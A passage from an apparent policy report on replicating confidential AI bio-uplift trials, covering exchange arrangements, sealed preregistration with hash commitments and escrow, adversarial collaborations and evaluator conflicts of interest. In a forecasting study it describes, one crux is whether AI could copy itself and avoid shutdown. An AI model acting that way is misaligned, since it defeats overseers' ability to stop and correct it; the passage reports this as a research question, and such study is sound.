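US law gives some protection to joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against any harm to competition. If the companies notify the authorities, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages, instead of the usual three times that amount. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The Forum reports that its system protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust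 law, but it has not published its legal reasoning, so companies outside the Forum can't readily reuse that reasoning.

Competition law is therefore a weak excuse for refusing an exchange, though it is a reason to design one carefully. The excuse is even weaker when the second team works for a government institute or a university, because no competitor needs to see the records.

### Pairwise exchange, a neutral hub or a government programme

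In a pairwise exchange, two organisations agree to check each other's trials. This is the quickest arrangement to start because only two sets of lawyers have to approve it, but it becomes cumbersome as more organisations join. The Forum's six companies and the two government institutes would need 28 contracts (8 × 7 / 2) for every pair to have one. Eight contracts would be enough if each organisation checked only the next one in a circle, but then each trial would get only one outside check. Paired rivals may also check each other leniently in the hope of getting the same treatment.

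If the eight used a neutral hub, each would sign one contract with it, and the hub would hold the protocols and run every trial. Rivals would not have to see one another's rubrics, and the hub could use the same control arm and anchor task throughout. But if the hub ran every trial the same way, its mistakes would affect all of them. A leak from the hub would also expose everyone's material.

A standards body planned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could become a hub for sharing trials, though no public plan has it running uplift trials. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA),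 a private body that oversees US brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without similar oversight, outsiders would have good reason to doubt that the new body could publish a result its founders disliked.

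A government programme could handle classified material, would not depend on the companies for its budget, and could keep its tasks secret from them. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST is already building a general evaluation platform that grades AI models on data only NIST provides. Doing the same in an uplift trial would keep a developer from preparing its model for the task.

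Money would be a serious constraint in the US. ABC News puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year. A rerun with 636 participants would use about half of that, based on the earlier rough estimate of $4.9 million. The British institute's annual budget is about eight times as large, so the same trial would use roughly 6 percent of it. A government programme is also vulnerable to politics, as the American pause on publication shows. A rule that the short statement is published automatically would be at least as important for a government programme as for a company.

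| Layout | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise exchange | Two organisations can start alone | Many contracts; rivals may go easy on each other |
| Neutral hub that runs every trial | One contract each; comparable methods | Repeats its own mistakes; depends on who funds it |
| Government programme | Can handle classified material and hidden tasks | Political control over staff and publication |

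A hub would work better if it held the documents and enforced the contracts but hired different teams to run the trials. Companies would still sign only one contract each, and the teams could recruit and grade independently. Government institutes could supply graders with security clearances and run the few trials that need classified material.

The first replication could happen before all this is in place. One developer and AISI could start with a released model and a harmless task, for which the rubric and individual results pose little danger. They would still have to agree on consent, model access and publication, and their contract could serve as a template for a trial that has to be confidential.

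## Registering and storing study plans in secret

A contract can require the first team to hand over its study plan, but the second team also needs to know that nobody rewrote the plan after seeing the results. Researchers usually show this by preregistering the study, which normally means putting a dated plan in a public registry. A team running a secret trial can't publish its whole plan, because it may contain the tasks and grading rubric.

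Without a dated plan, a team can switch to a more convenient endpoint, run several analyses and report only one, or never mention the trial at all. In Active Site's trial, the gain in cell culture among regular attenders was statistically significant, so a team free to choose its main outcome afterwards could have announced a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core sequence as their main outcome, so they reported a null result as their main finding.

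Another risk is optional stopping, which means collecting data until the result looks good. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that all these problems get worse when the participants are AI agents, because researchers can rerun an experiment under many settings at almost no cost. Uplift trials with people are expensive to repeat, but researchers can still regrade the plans or try another analysis for little money.

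### Fixing a plan without publishing it

With a hash commitment, a team can show later that a document existed on a certain date without letting anyone read it at the time. For an uplift trial, it would work like this:

1. The team writes the complete plan and saves it as a file that nobody will edit again.
2. A computer generates a long random string, and the team adds it to the end of the plan.
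3. The team runs the combined text through a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code. One called SHA-256 gives a code of 64 characters.
4. The team publishes the code somewhere that adds its own date and doesn't allow later changes.
5. After the trial, the team gives the plan and the random string to an authorized checker, who computes the code again and compares it with the published one.

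*Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) gives the published code as C = H(v | n), where H is the hash function, v is the plan, n is the random string, and the bar means that n directly follows v.

Even a tiny edit changes the code completely. SHA-256 turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a code that starts with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop at the end gives a code that starts with ef537f25. A team that changed "60 points" to "50 points" in its plan would fail the check. To cheat, the team would need two different plans with the same code, and nobody has publicly produced two texts that share a SHA-256 code. Someone might find a weakness later, so a team that expects to rely on a commitment for many years could publish codes from two unrelated hash functions.

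The random string stops a rival from guessing the plan. If a rival knows the plan's template and has to guess only which of 20 endpoints, 50 sample sizes and 10 pass marks the team chose, there are 10,000 possible plans. A laptop could compute all their codes in about a second and see which one matches the team's. Adding a random string of 128 bits gives each plan about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes, far too many to try.

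To check a study plan against its published code, a checker needs the exact file. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of AI coding assistants, published codes for its 15 planning documents. Six of the copies prepared for anonymous review had a changed author line, and those six failed the check while the other nine passed. A plan would also fail if a team blacked out one hazardous sentence.

A team can seal its plan in separate parts, each with its own random string and code. It could then open the statistical plan to everyone and the rubric only to a cleared checker. Much of the plan may not need sealing. The team could register in plain text whatever falls in the Frontier Model Forum's public reporting tier, and seal only the tasks, the rubric and the detailed threat model.

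### What a matching code leaves open

A matching code shows that the document is unchanged, but the date has to come from someone outside the team. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of language models, reports that its plan was frozen at 09:16:03 on 26 October 2026, but acknowledges that the time appears only in the researchers' own private repository. *The Recall Trap* (2026) is stricter and does not count a plan as preregistered if the only evidence of its age is the date on a working note, which anyone can change. *TypedCSIP* (2026) used the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free public registry that adds its own timestamp and creates a new record for every revision.

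A team can also seal several plans and reveal only the one that suits its results. Suppose AI access makes no difference, and a team seals ten plans that each name a different main endpoint. If the endpoints are unrelated, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5 percent level. The team can then reveal only that plan, and its code will match and its date will be genuine.

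To prevent this, a registry could give each team a single numbered series of commitments, and the checker could refuse to confirm any result until the team had accounted for every number. The index in *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) is a useful model. It lists all the paper's registered plans and shows which version governs each analysis. The researchers could add amendments but not overwrite earlier ones.

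Numbering does not reveal a trial that the team never registered, or one that it registered under another name. The checker could look for these trials in other people's records, because each trial needs approval from an ethics board and payments to participants, and many need access to a model without its safeguards. If an ethics board approved four trials and the team's series covers three, the team has to explain the difference. The checker also needs the outcome of every trial, since Kelly and colleagues warn that registration protects only weakly against selective reporting if teams don't disclose outcomes.

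A code cannot make a vague plan precise or a bad trial good. A plan that says "Experts will judge whether AI gave a meaningful advantage" would pass the check and still let the team decide afterwards what "meaningful" meant. A usable plan would state the pass mark, the number of graders, how their disagreements will be resolved, and how the analysts will count people who drop out.

### Depositing the plan with a third party

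A commitment can't be checked if the team loses the file or refuses to reveal it, and another team can't rerun a trial from a 64-character code. Escrow can solve both problems. The first team deposits its documents with a custodian, who confirms that they match the published codes and releases them only under agreed conditions.

The deposit should contain everything another team would need to repeat the trial, including the tasks, rubric, recruitment criteria, analysis script and the AI model's exact label. It could also include forecasts of the result, which METR considers a very useful reference point for the Active Site trial. After the trial, the first team should add the raw results before its analysts learn who was in which arm, so that nobody can quietly edit the records afterwards.

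A government institute or national laboratory could act as custodian, since it already has secure storage and cleared staff. If a company doesn't want officials to have a readable copy, it could encrypt the documents and give the file to one custodian and the key to another. Neither custodian could then check that the deposit was complete, so a cleared inspector should do that before the company encrypts it.

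Release conditions matter more than the choice of custodian. If the first team has to approve every release, it can turn away anyone it expects to be critical. It has less control if the custodian must release the documents on a fixed date, at the request of any team on an agreed list, or whenever the developer cites the result in a decision about safeguards. A team doing an exact rerun should receive all the documents, but a team designing its own trial should see very little until it has registered its plan, because it may otherwise copy the original's assumptions.

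The custodian could also control the analysis. *PeQES* (2021) proposes a platform for surveys and similar studies that holds an analysis script approved by an ethics board. When the study period ends or enough people have taken part, the platform closes data collection and runs the script exactly once. A secret uplift trial would require two changes to the proposal, because it has researchers publish the study's specification and also lets them start the analysis themselves.

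*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a machine-learning study, used software that blocked access to the test data unless the registered plan was in place and unmodified. The researchers wrote and ran the software themselves, so readers have to trust that nobody bypassed it. In an uplift trial, a custodian could hold the list of who was in which arm and release it to the analysts only after receiving their final plan and the ungrouped results.

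### Private registries and cleared referees

Existing registries offer some privacy. The OSF lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years. AsPredicted, the registry Active Site used, keeps an entry private unless its authors release it. Neither is suitable for a hazardous rubric, because the registry's staff or anyone who broke into its servers could read the text, and the OSF would eventually publish it. Permanent privacy also makes it easy to forget a trial with unwelcome results. A team could still use either registry for the harmless parts of its plan and the codes for the rest.

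Registering a plan doesn't check its quality. Some academic journals do check it, through registered reports, in which referees review the plan before data collection and, if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result. For a secret trial, a few referees with security clearances could review the plan and point out a vague endpoint or an unrealistic task while the team still had time to change it. The promise to publish could cover a short public statement of the outcome.

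Developers on tight release schedules would object to waiting for referees to review a plan, so referees could approve most of it before the model exists, leaving only the model's label to add. Referees would also need the power to reject a plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 25 percent for outside vetting of its test protocols, partly because the developer would seek outside input only "as deemed appropriate". It recommended making this input compulsory and having outsiders confirm that the methods are sound, not just offer information.

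### What a checker could have verified at Active Site

Active Site registered its trial before participants began work. It registered a separate statistical analysis plan after the trial started but before unblinding, when the analysts learned who was in which arm. This plan included the change to Fisher's exact test.

The team also changed three success criteria. On the second day, it added an easier pass mark for measuring liquids because few people were passing the test, which they had to do before moving on. Before anyone submitted DNA samples, it cut the required amount from 5 micrograms to 1 microgram, to match what the supplied kits could produce. After the trial but before unblinding, it lowered the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, based on what its own staff could achieve with the limited materials.

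The analysts could not have chosen these changes to favour one arm if the blinding held. Two coordinators knew the assignments, but they had no part in the design, assessment or analysis. A blinded change can still alter the result by chance. The published success rates for virus production use the lower threshold. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting the results under both the original and the revised criteria, which would show readers whether the change mattered.

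The random assignment is easier to check. Heaton (2019), in *ROBERT*, points out that a researcher who has the full list of participants at the start can assign everyone at once, and calls this "a wonderful opportunity for shenanigans". The researcher could draw the groups ten times and keep the best draw without anyone outside knowing. Active Site also assigned everyone at once, but it ruled out redraws by registering in advance when it would read its random numbers. It took them from a public NIST service that issues a new 512-bit random string about once a minute.

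If a team can reorder its list of participants after the number appears, it can still change who ends up in which arm, so it should publish a code for the ordered list beforehand. The number also has to be one that nobody could have known when the team chose its method. For TypedCSIP, researchers derived the starting numbers for their computer runs from the code of an earlier registered plan. That made the choice traceable, but they already knew the code when they wrote the rule, so a future public number would be safer for assigning people to arms.

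NIST also houses the US government's AI testing centre, so a sceptic might object to using NIST's random numbers in a trial that the centre helped run. Two teams could generate their own number instead. Each would publish a hash commitment to a random number, then both would reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither team could steer the result, although the team that revealed second could work out the result first and back out.

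Had Active Site kept all its documents secret and published only their codes, a cleared checker could still have confirmed a good deal.

| What Active Site reported | What the checker could confirm | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before the trial | The plan matches a code older than the first attendance records | Whether the team had sealed other plans elsewhere |
| Analysis plan before unblinding | The plan matches a code older than the analysts' first access to the assignments, if someone logged it | Whether anyone had told the analysts which arm was ahead |
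| Assignment by public random number | Running the program again produces the same groups | Whether the team had fixed the participant list in time |
| Success criteria changed for practical reasons | Dated amendments and the staff's own test results | Whether the team would have made the changes if more people had been passing |

The ethics board approved the protocol and every amendment, so its files could have provided an independent record of when each change was made, even if Active Site had never published a code.

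People without clearance could have confirmed only that certain codes appeared on certain dates, and would have had to trust the checker for everything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates outside auditors who use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety claims. Such an auditor could serve as the checker.

### Whether preregistration changes results

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and because many of the registered reports were replications.

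*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a similar pattern in large US government-funded trials on heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when a public US registry opened, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Ordinary treatment had also improved by then, which left new treatments less room to do better, so registration may explain only part of the change.

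Registration doesn't stop teams from departing from their plans. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in leading medical journals against their registered outcomes, and 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a correction letter. They could do this because they could read the plans. With sealed plans, only the authorized checker could find such discrepancies, so someone has to schedule and pay for that work.

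Confidential files can also reveal unpublished trials. Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used records that drug companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator had judged 36 trials negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, and journal articles presented another 11 as positive.

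These findings mostly concern researchers who wanted a positive result. An AI developer may prefer a null result, and preregistration protects much less against that bias. A developer could register a trial with ten people in each arm, follow the plan exactly and publish everything. If AI raised scores by half a standard deviation, the trial would miss the effect about four times in five. Referees would have to reject the plan before the trial began, because the dates and codes would show no problem afterwards.

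## Joint studies by researchers who disagree about the risk

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect opposite results design a study together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. A developer that hopes to find no uplift can register a trial too small to detect any, but a critic with a say in the design would object before the trial started.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration". In an early example in 2001, he and Ralph Hertwig tested their disagreement about a common mistake in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on the experiments but interpreted the results differently. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe the method in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests.

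Each side usually begins by describing the other's position fairly and stating what it expects the study to find. The two sides then agree on a test, appoint a neutral arbiter and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are. Preregistration holds a team only to its own plan, whereas in a joint study the people most likely to dismiss the result have also approved the plan.

### Two theories of consciousness

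The best-known recent joint study tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory links consciousness to how strongly a network of brain cells influences itself, and places it mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this process.

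Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan for the study in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the main results appeared in Nature. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* that 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways, each in at least two laboratories. Supporters of the theories helped write the predictions and pass-or-fail criteria, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

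Both theories failed important tests. The workspace theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappeared, but the researchers did not find one. Weak equipment probably does not explain this, because they detected a strong burst in the same region when the image appeared. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image, but it failed a more central test, which required regions there to stay synchronised for that whole time.

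Ferrante and colleagues did not name a winner and gave each side space to interpret the results. Proponents of integrated information theory wrote that the findings supported their overall claim. Proponents of the workspace theory published their own reading, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the wider debate as acrimonious at times. In 2023, after the first results came out, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

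The design left each side some room to explain away a failure. A theorist could change the predicted brain region while keeping the mathematical core of the theory. The synchronisation test also relied partly on electrodes implanted in patients. Only 12 of these were in the early visual areas most relevant to integrated information theory, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers planning an uplift trial could look for such gaps by asking each side beforehand how it would explain away an unfavourable result.

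### Sceptics and worriers about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a similar approach to the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, by 2100. No experiment can settle that question soon. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks in 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The concerned participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others.

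The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held about 35 moderated video calls, in which each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds about the longer-term risk.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political response to the newly released GPT-4 rather than to anything the sceptics had told them. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only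 about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Eight weeks of discussion produced no new evidence on either point. The project later appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

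Biological uplift is a better subject for joint studies because a trial can produce a result within months. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds more than theory would.

### What stops novices at the bench

Researchers disagree about why AI access made so little difference to the main result in Active Site's trial, and about whether novices were the right people to test.

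One explanation is that a chatbot can't give novices the hands-on skill they lack. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory work from mentors, and that it depends on muscle memory and sense memory they could not get from reading the entire internet. Participants in both arms preferred YouTube to any single AI model, which fits this view. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching sterile technique and what healthy cells look like.

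Jia and colleagues reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, even without supervision, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that this expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

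Active Site's results by task fit poorly with the hands-on explanation. Experts expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on touch and sight, yet more than half of the control arm succeeded at it, and the AI arm had its largest lead there. The AI arm fell behind only in DNA assembly, which begins with a problem that people can solve on a computer. If novices given a correct plan by an expert, but no practical help, mostly succeeded at the bench, that would be strong evidence against the hands-on explanation.

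Another explanation is that the AI models gave bad advice in 2025 and have since improved. Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm requested its first materials for DNA assembly sooner than the control arm, but the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues showed that many of those participants had unworkable plans. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes involved. Nobody has yet published a trial showing that better advice leads to more finished work. This explanation would probably be wrong if chat logs from a new trial showed that current models gave correct advice and the AI arm still finished no more often than the control arm.

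Other critics think novices are the wrong group to study. Someone with training can ask precise questions and spot a wrong answer, so trained people may benefit from a new model well before novices do. On this view, trials that test only novices reveal the risk too late. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a government biodefence researcher.

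People who favour novice trials point out that novices far outnumber trained biologists. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, the United States would have about 300 such people among its 300 million residents, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. A trained attacker would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose equal risk, which is possible if almost no novice could succeed. The calculation also assumes that training has no connection with intent, which nobody has established.

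The published trials provide little evidence about who gains more from AI. In Active Site's cell culture task, the effect of AI did not clearly depend on earlier biology experience (P = 0.27), but everyone in the trial was close to a beginner. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, although it expects recruiting them and defining success to be harder. Experts vary so much that it may be best to have each person work both with and without AI, in random order.

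If novices gained at least as much as trained people from the same model on the same task, that would count against the case for studying trained people. The two sides would first have to agree on how to measure the gain. Otherwise, each could claim to have won if trained people gained more in percentage points but novices had the larger risk ratio.

### Forecasts of the Active Site result

Before Active Site's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Active Site had approached the institute in August 2025, the last month of the trial. The table shows their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete the core sequence.

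| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Even the superforecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, and chance is unlikely to explain the error. If 16 percent of such novices could finish with AI, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes only about four times in 1,000.

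The virologists' predictions look worst in the table, but they predicted the smallest relative benefit. Dividing their two medians gives a risk ratio of 1.33, close to Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. The same calculation gives 2.0 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. The virologists' close match may be a coincidence, and a ratio of medians does not describe any one forecaster. Still, two camps that record predictions should also agree on how to score them, or each may choose the measure that makes its own predictions look better.

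Three months later, after learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together, perhaps partly because the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts.

This had only some features of an adversarial collaboration. The forecasters had no control over the trial's design, and nobody had sorted them into opposing camps or asked them to accept the trial as a fair test. They did say in advance how various results would change their estimates of the risk, which is worth copying. In the second survey, they predicted that 7 percent of the AI arm would succeed in a rerun with 2026 models and 11 percent in 2030. Anyone who thinks better advice has removed the main obstacle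 should expect much higher figures.

### How two camps could design one trial

Suppose some researchers think novices fail because they lack lab practice, while others think novices failed in 2025 because the models misled them. A trial with only an AI arm and a control arm would not settle their disagreement. If AI made no difference, the second group could say that the models were still making mistakes.

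The camps could add an arm whose participants get internet access and a correct plan written by an expert. DNA assembly would be a good task because it is harmless and has a planning stage and a bench stage. Before the trial, both camps would sign a table like this one.

| Expert plan compared with internet only | AI compared with internet only | Agreed interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Little gain | Little gain | Hands-on skill is the main obstacle |
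| Large gain | Large gain | Novices lacked information, and AI now supplies it |
| Large gain | Little gain | Novices lacked information, but AI did not supply it in a form they could use |
| Little gain | Large gain | AI helps in ways a fixed plan cannot, such as troubleshooting |

The skill camp would want participants with no bench experience, since people who had taken a laboratory course might already have the skill. The advice camp would want people who can use AI well. Hong and colleagues found that use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text) per person, and acknowledge that more proficient users might have achieved more. The camps could satisfy both requirements by recruiting people with no bench experience and giving every participant several days of AI training before randomisation, using examples from outside biology.

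They also have to define a "large gain". Each camp could privately write down the smallest rise that would change its advice about safeguards. If they settled on METR's example of 15 percentage points, the trial would have to detect a rise from 18 to 33 percent, using the control arm's rate for DNA assembly at Active Site as the baseline. That would take about 129 people per arm, or 387 in three arms, for 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold. If half of Active Site's costs were fixed, such a trial would cost about $3.4 million.

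If one camp insisted on detecting a rise of 5 points, the trial would need about 1,020 people per arm. The camps would probably have to design the trial to detect a rise of 15 points and agree that a smaller rise would leave the question open. A true comparison of novices with trained people would need many more participants, so it should be a separate trial.

Neither camp should grade the work. A sequencing machine can check the finished DNA, but people have to judge whether each participant's plan was workable. Each camp could nominate one grader, and the arbiter could choose a third to settle disagreements. None of the graders should know which arm a plan came from. A neutral laboratory should run the sessions, as in the consciousness study. Biosecurity is a small field, so a statistician from medicine might be a better arbiter than a biosecurity researcher. A developer with a commercial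 interest in the result should not choose the arbiter alone.

The arbiter can also check whether people's predictions are consistent. Suppose a member of the advice camp is 70 percent sure that current models substantially help novices. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the trial will find a large gain, which would make her 90 percent sure. Any other result must then lower her confidence to 40 percent on average, because 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. If she says she would still be 65 percent sure, her answers average 80 instead of 70. She has to revise one of them before the trial begins, so that the result can't influence which one she changes. Rosenberg and colleagues collected similar forecasts to find out which questions would change people's minds.

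### When a compromise satisfies nobody

Researchers who disagree about the risk can end up designing a trial that neither side believes in. If one side wants to give participants one week and the other wants eight, they might settle on four. Either side could then dismiss an unwelcome result by saying it had wanted a different trial.

Choosing a midpoint between the two camps' preferences is usually a mistake. The camps could instead assign half the participants to each time limit, though that would require more people. Letting each camp control the features it cares about most would require fewer. The advice camp could choose the AI model and the training, while the skill camp sets the standard for finished work. Each camp would then find it harder to blame an unwelcome result on the parts it had chosen.

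Some disagreements will remain after any affordable trial. If neither side can name a result that would change its mind, the arbiter should cancel the trial and publish the reason. Decision-makers would at least learn that the dispute is about something the trial would not measure, such as how many people want to carry out an attack.

### Losing in secret

Public commitments make a defeat embarrassing to ignore. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* links the concession to results from the same collaboration that tested the two theories. If the bet had been secret, Koch could have stayed silent and few people would have noticed.

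If the results of a confidential uplift trial go against one side, that side could claim that outsiders would understand its position if they could see the restricted material.

Predictions are often safe to publish even when the task is dangerous. A camp could state that it expects between 5 and 12 percent of the AI arm to succeed and would change its advice if more than 25 percent did. Nobody could learn how to make a weapon from those numbers. The arbiter could later announce which camp's range contained the result. If even the success rate were too sensitive to publish, the camps could give signed predictions to the officials and company safety committees that rely on their advice, so that a camp that predicted wrongly would still lose credibility with those people.

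A defeat seen only by a small group of colleagues is weaker than a public one, because the colleagues may be forgiving and some will share the loser's views. So it is better to keep as much of the dispute as possible out of secret trials. Researchers can use harmless DNA to test whether novices lack skill or good advice, and publish everything except participants' personal details. They would need secrecy mainly for questions about weapons, such as whether success at the harmless task predicts success at a dangerous one.

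## Conflicts of interest when developers test one another's models

Two groups of researchers who disagree about the risk can still both want a joint trial to show who is right. AI developers that test one another's models also have sales and release dates at stake. They are among the few organisations equipped to rerun a confidential trial, so it matters which way their interests would push the result.

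### What each party stands to gain

A developer testing a rival's model has an incentive to find high uplift, because the rival may then have to delay the model or add safeguards that turn away paying biologists. For the same reason, the rival has an incentive to find low uplift.

Developers that repeatedly test each other's models may be lenient in return for lenient treatment, which would push both results towards low uplift. This is harder to detect than overly harsh testing of a competitor because the two lenient results agree with each other. Developers may also share an interest in low results if one alarming trial could lead to new rules for the whole industry.

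Testing also gives a developer a close look at how a rival's model works, and the rival's precautions might bias the result. A company that fears copying may supply the model without its best tools or with tight limits on use, so participants get less help than a determined user would, and the trial understates uplift. Such fears are realistic. In August 2025, the month OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models.

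A contractor that wants more work from the developer of the tested model has a reason to find low uplift, or to report an inconclusive result that calls for another trial. One funded by people worried about AI has a reason to find high uplift. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people consider AI a grave danger. These conflicts are becoming more pressing because Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

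A government institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It might soften its wording or report bad news only in private, and the public record would then understate uplift. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that leading AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations. A company that can withdraw such a promise has some leverage over evaluators who rely on it. An institute may also want to protect its own country's companies, or to find something alarming shortly before its budget is up for renewal.

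### What happened when drug companies tested rivals' drugs

Drug companies have run trials of their competitors' products for decades. In 2006, Heres, Davis and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another (*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*). They replaced the drugs' names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" in 30 abstracts from company-funded trials. Two physicians who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's.

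Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them, so the results can't all be right.

Heres and colleagues looked for explanations in the trials' methods. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 milligrams a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working better. Risperidone's manufacturer tested it at 2 to 6 milligrams, while competitors consistently used more, and some allowed up to 12. Competitors also often capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams, although 20 was the most effective dose. In a few trials, the sponsor's drug counted as equivalent to the other drug if it had just over 60 percent of the other's effect.

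Some of the bias was in the reporting. Sponsors described favourable results in detail but gave unfavourable ones a single sentence at the end or omitted them. Some presented one trial on several conference posters with different first authors, which made it look like several independent studies. Readers could similarly mistake one secret uplift trial for several replications if a developer, a contractor and a government institute each described it in a separate document.

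Heres and colleagues caution that they did not prove that any of these choices changed a result, which would require repeating a trial without the suspected flaw. They considered most of the flaws subtle and did not accuse the companies of deliberately misleading anyone.

The pattern extends well beyond antipsychotics. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers on drug and device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable effectiveness results (95 percent interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64 percent of the sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results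 less often.

Lundh and colleagues could not explain the more favorable results of sponsored studies with the standard checklist for judging a trial's quality. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most items and better on blinding. A reviewer who confirmed that an uplift trial had randomized its participants and blinded its graders might therefore still miss the sponsor's influence.

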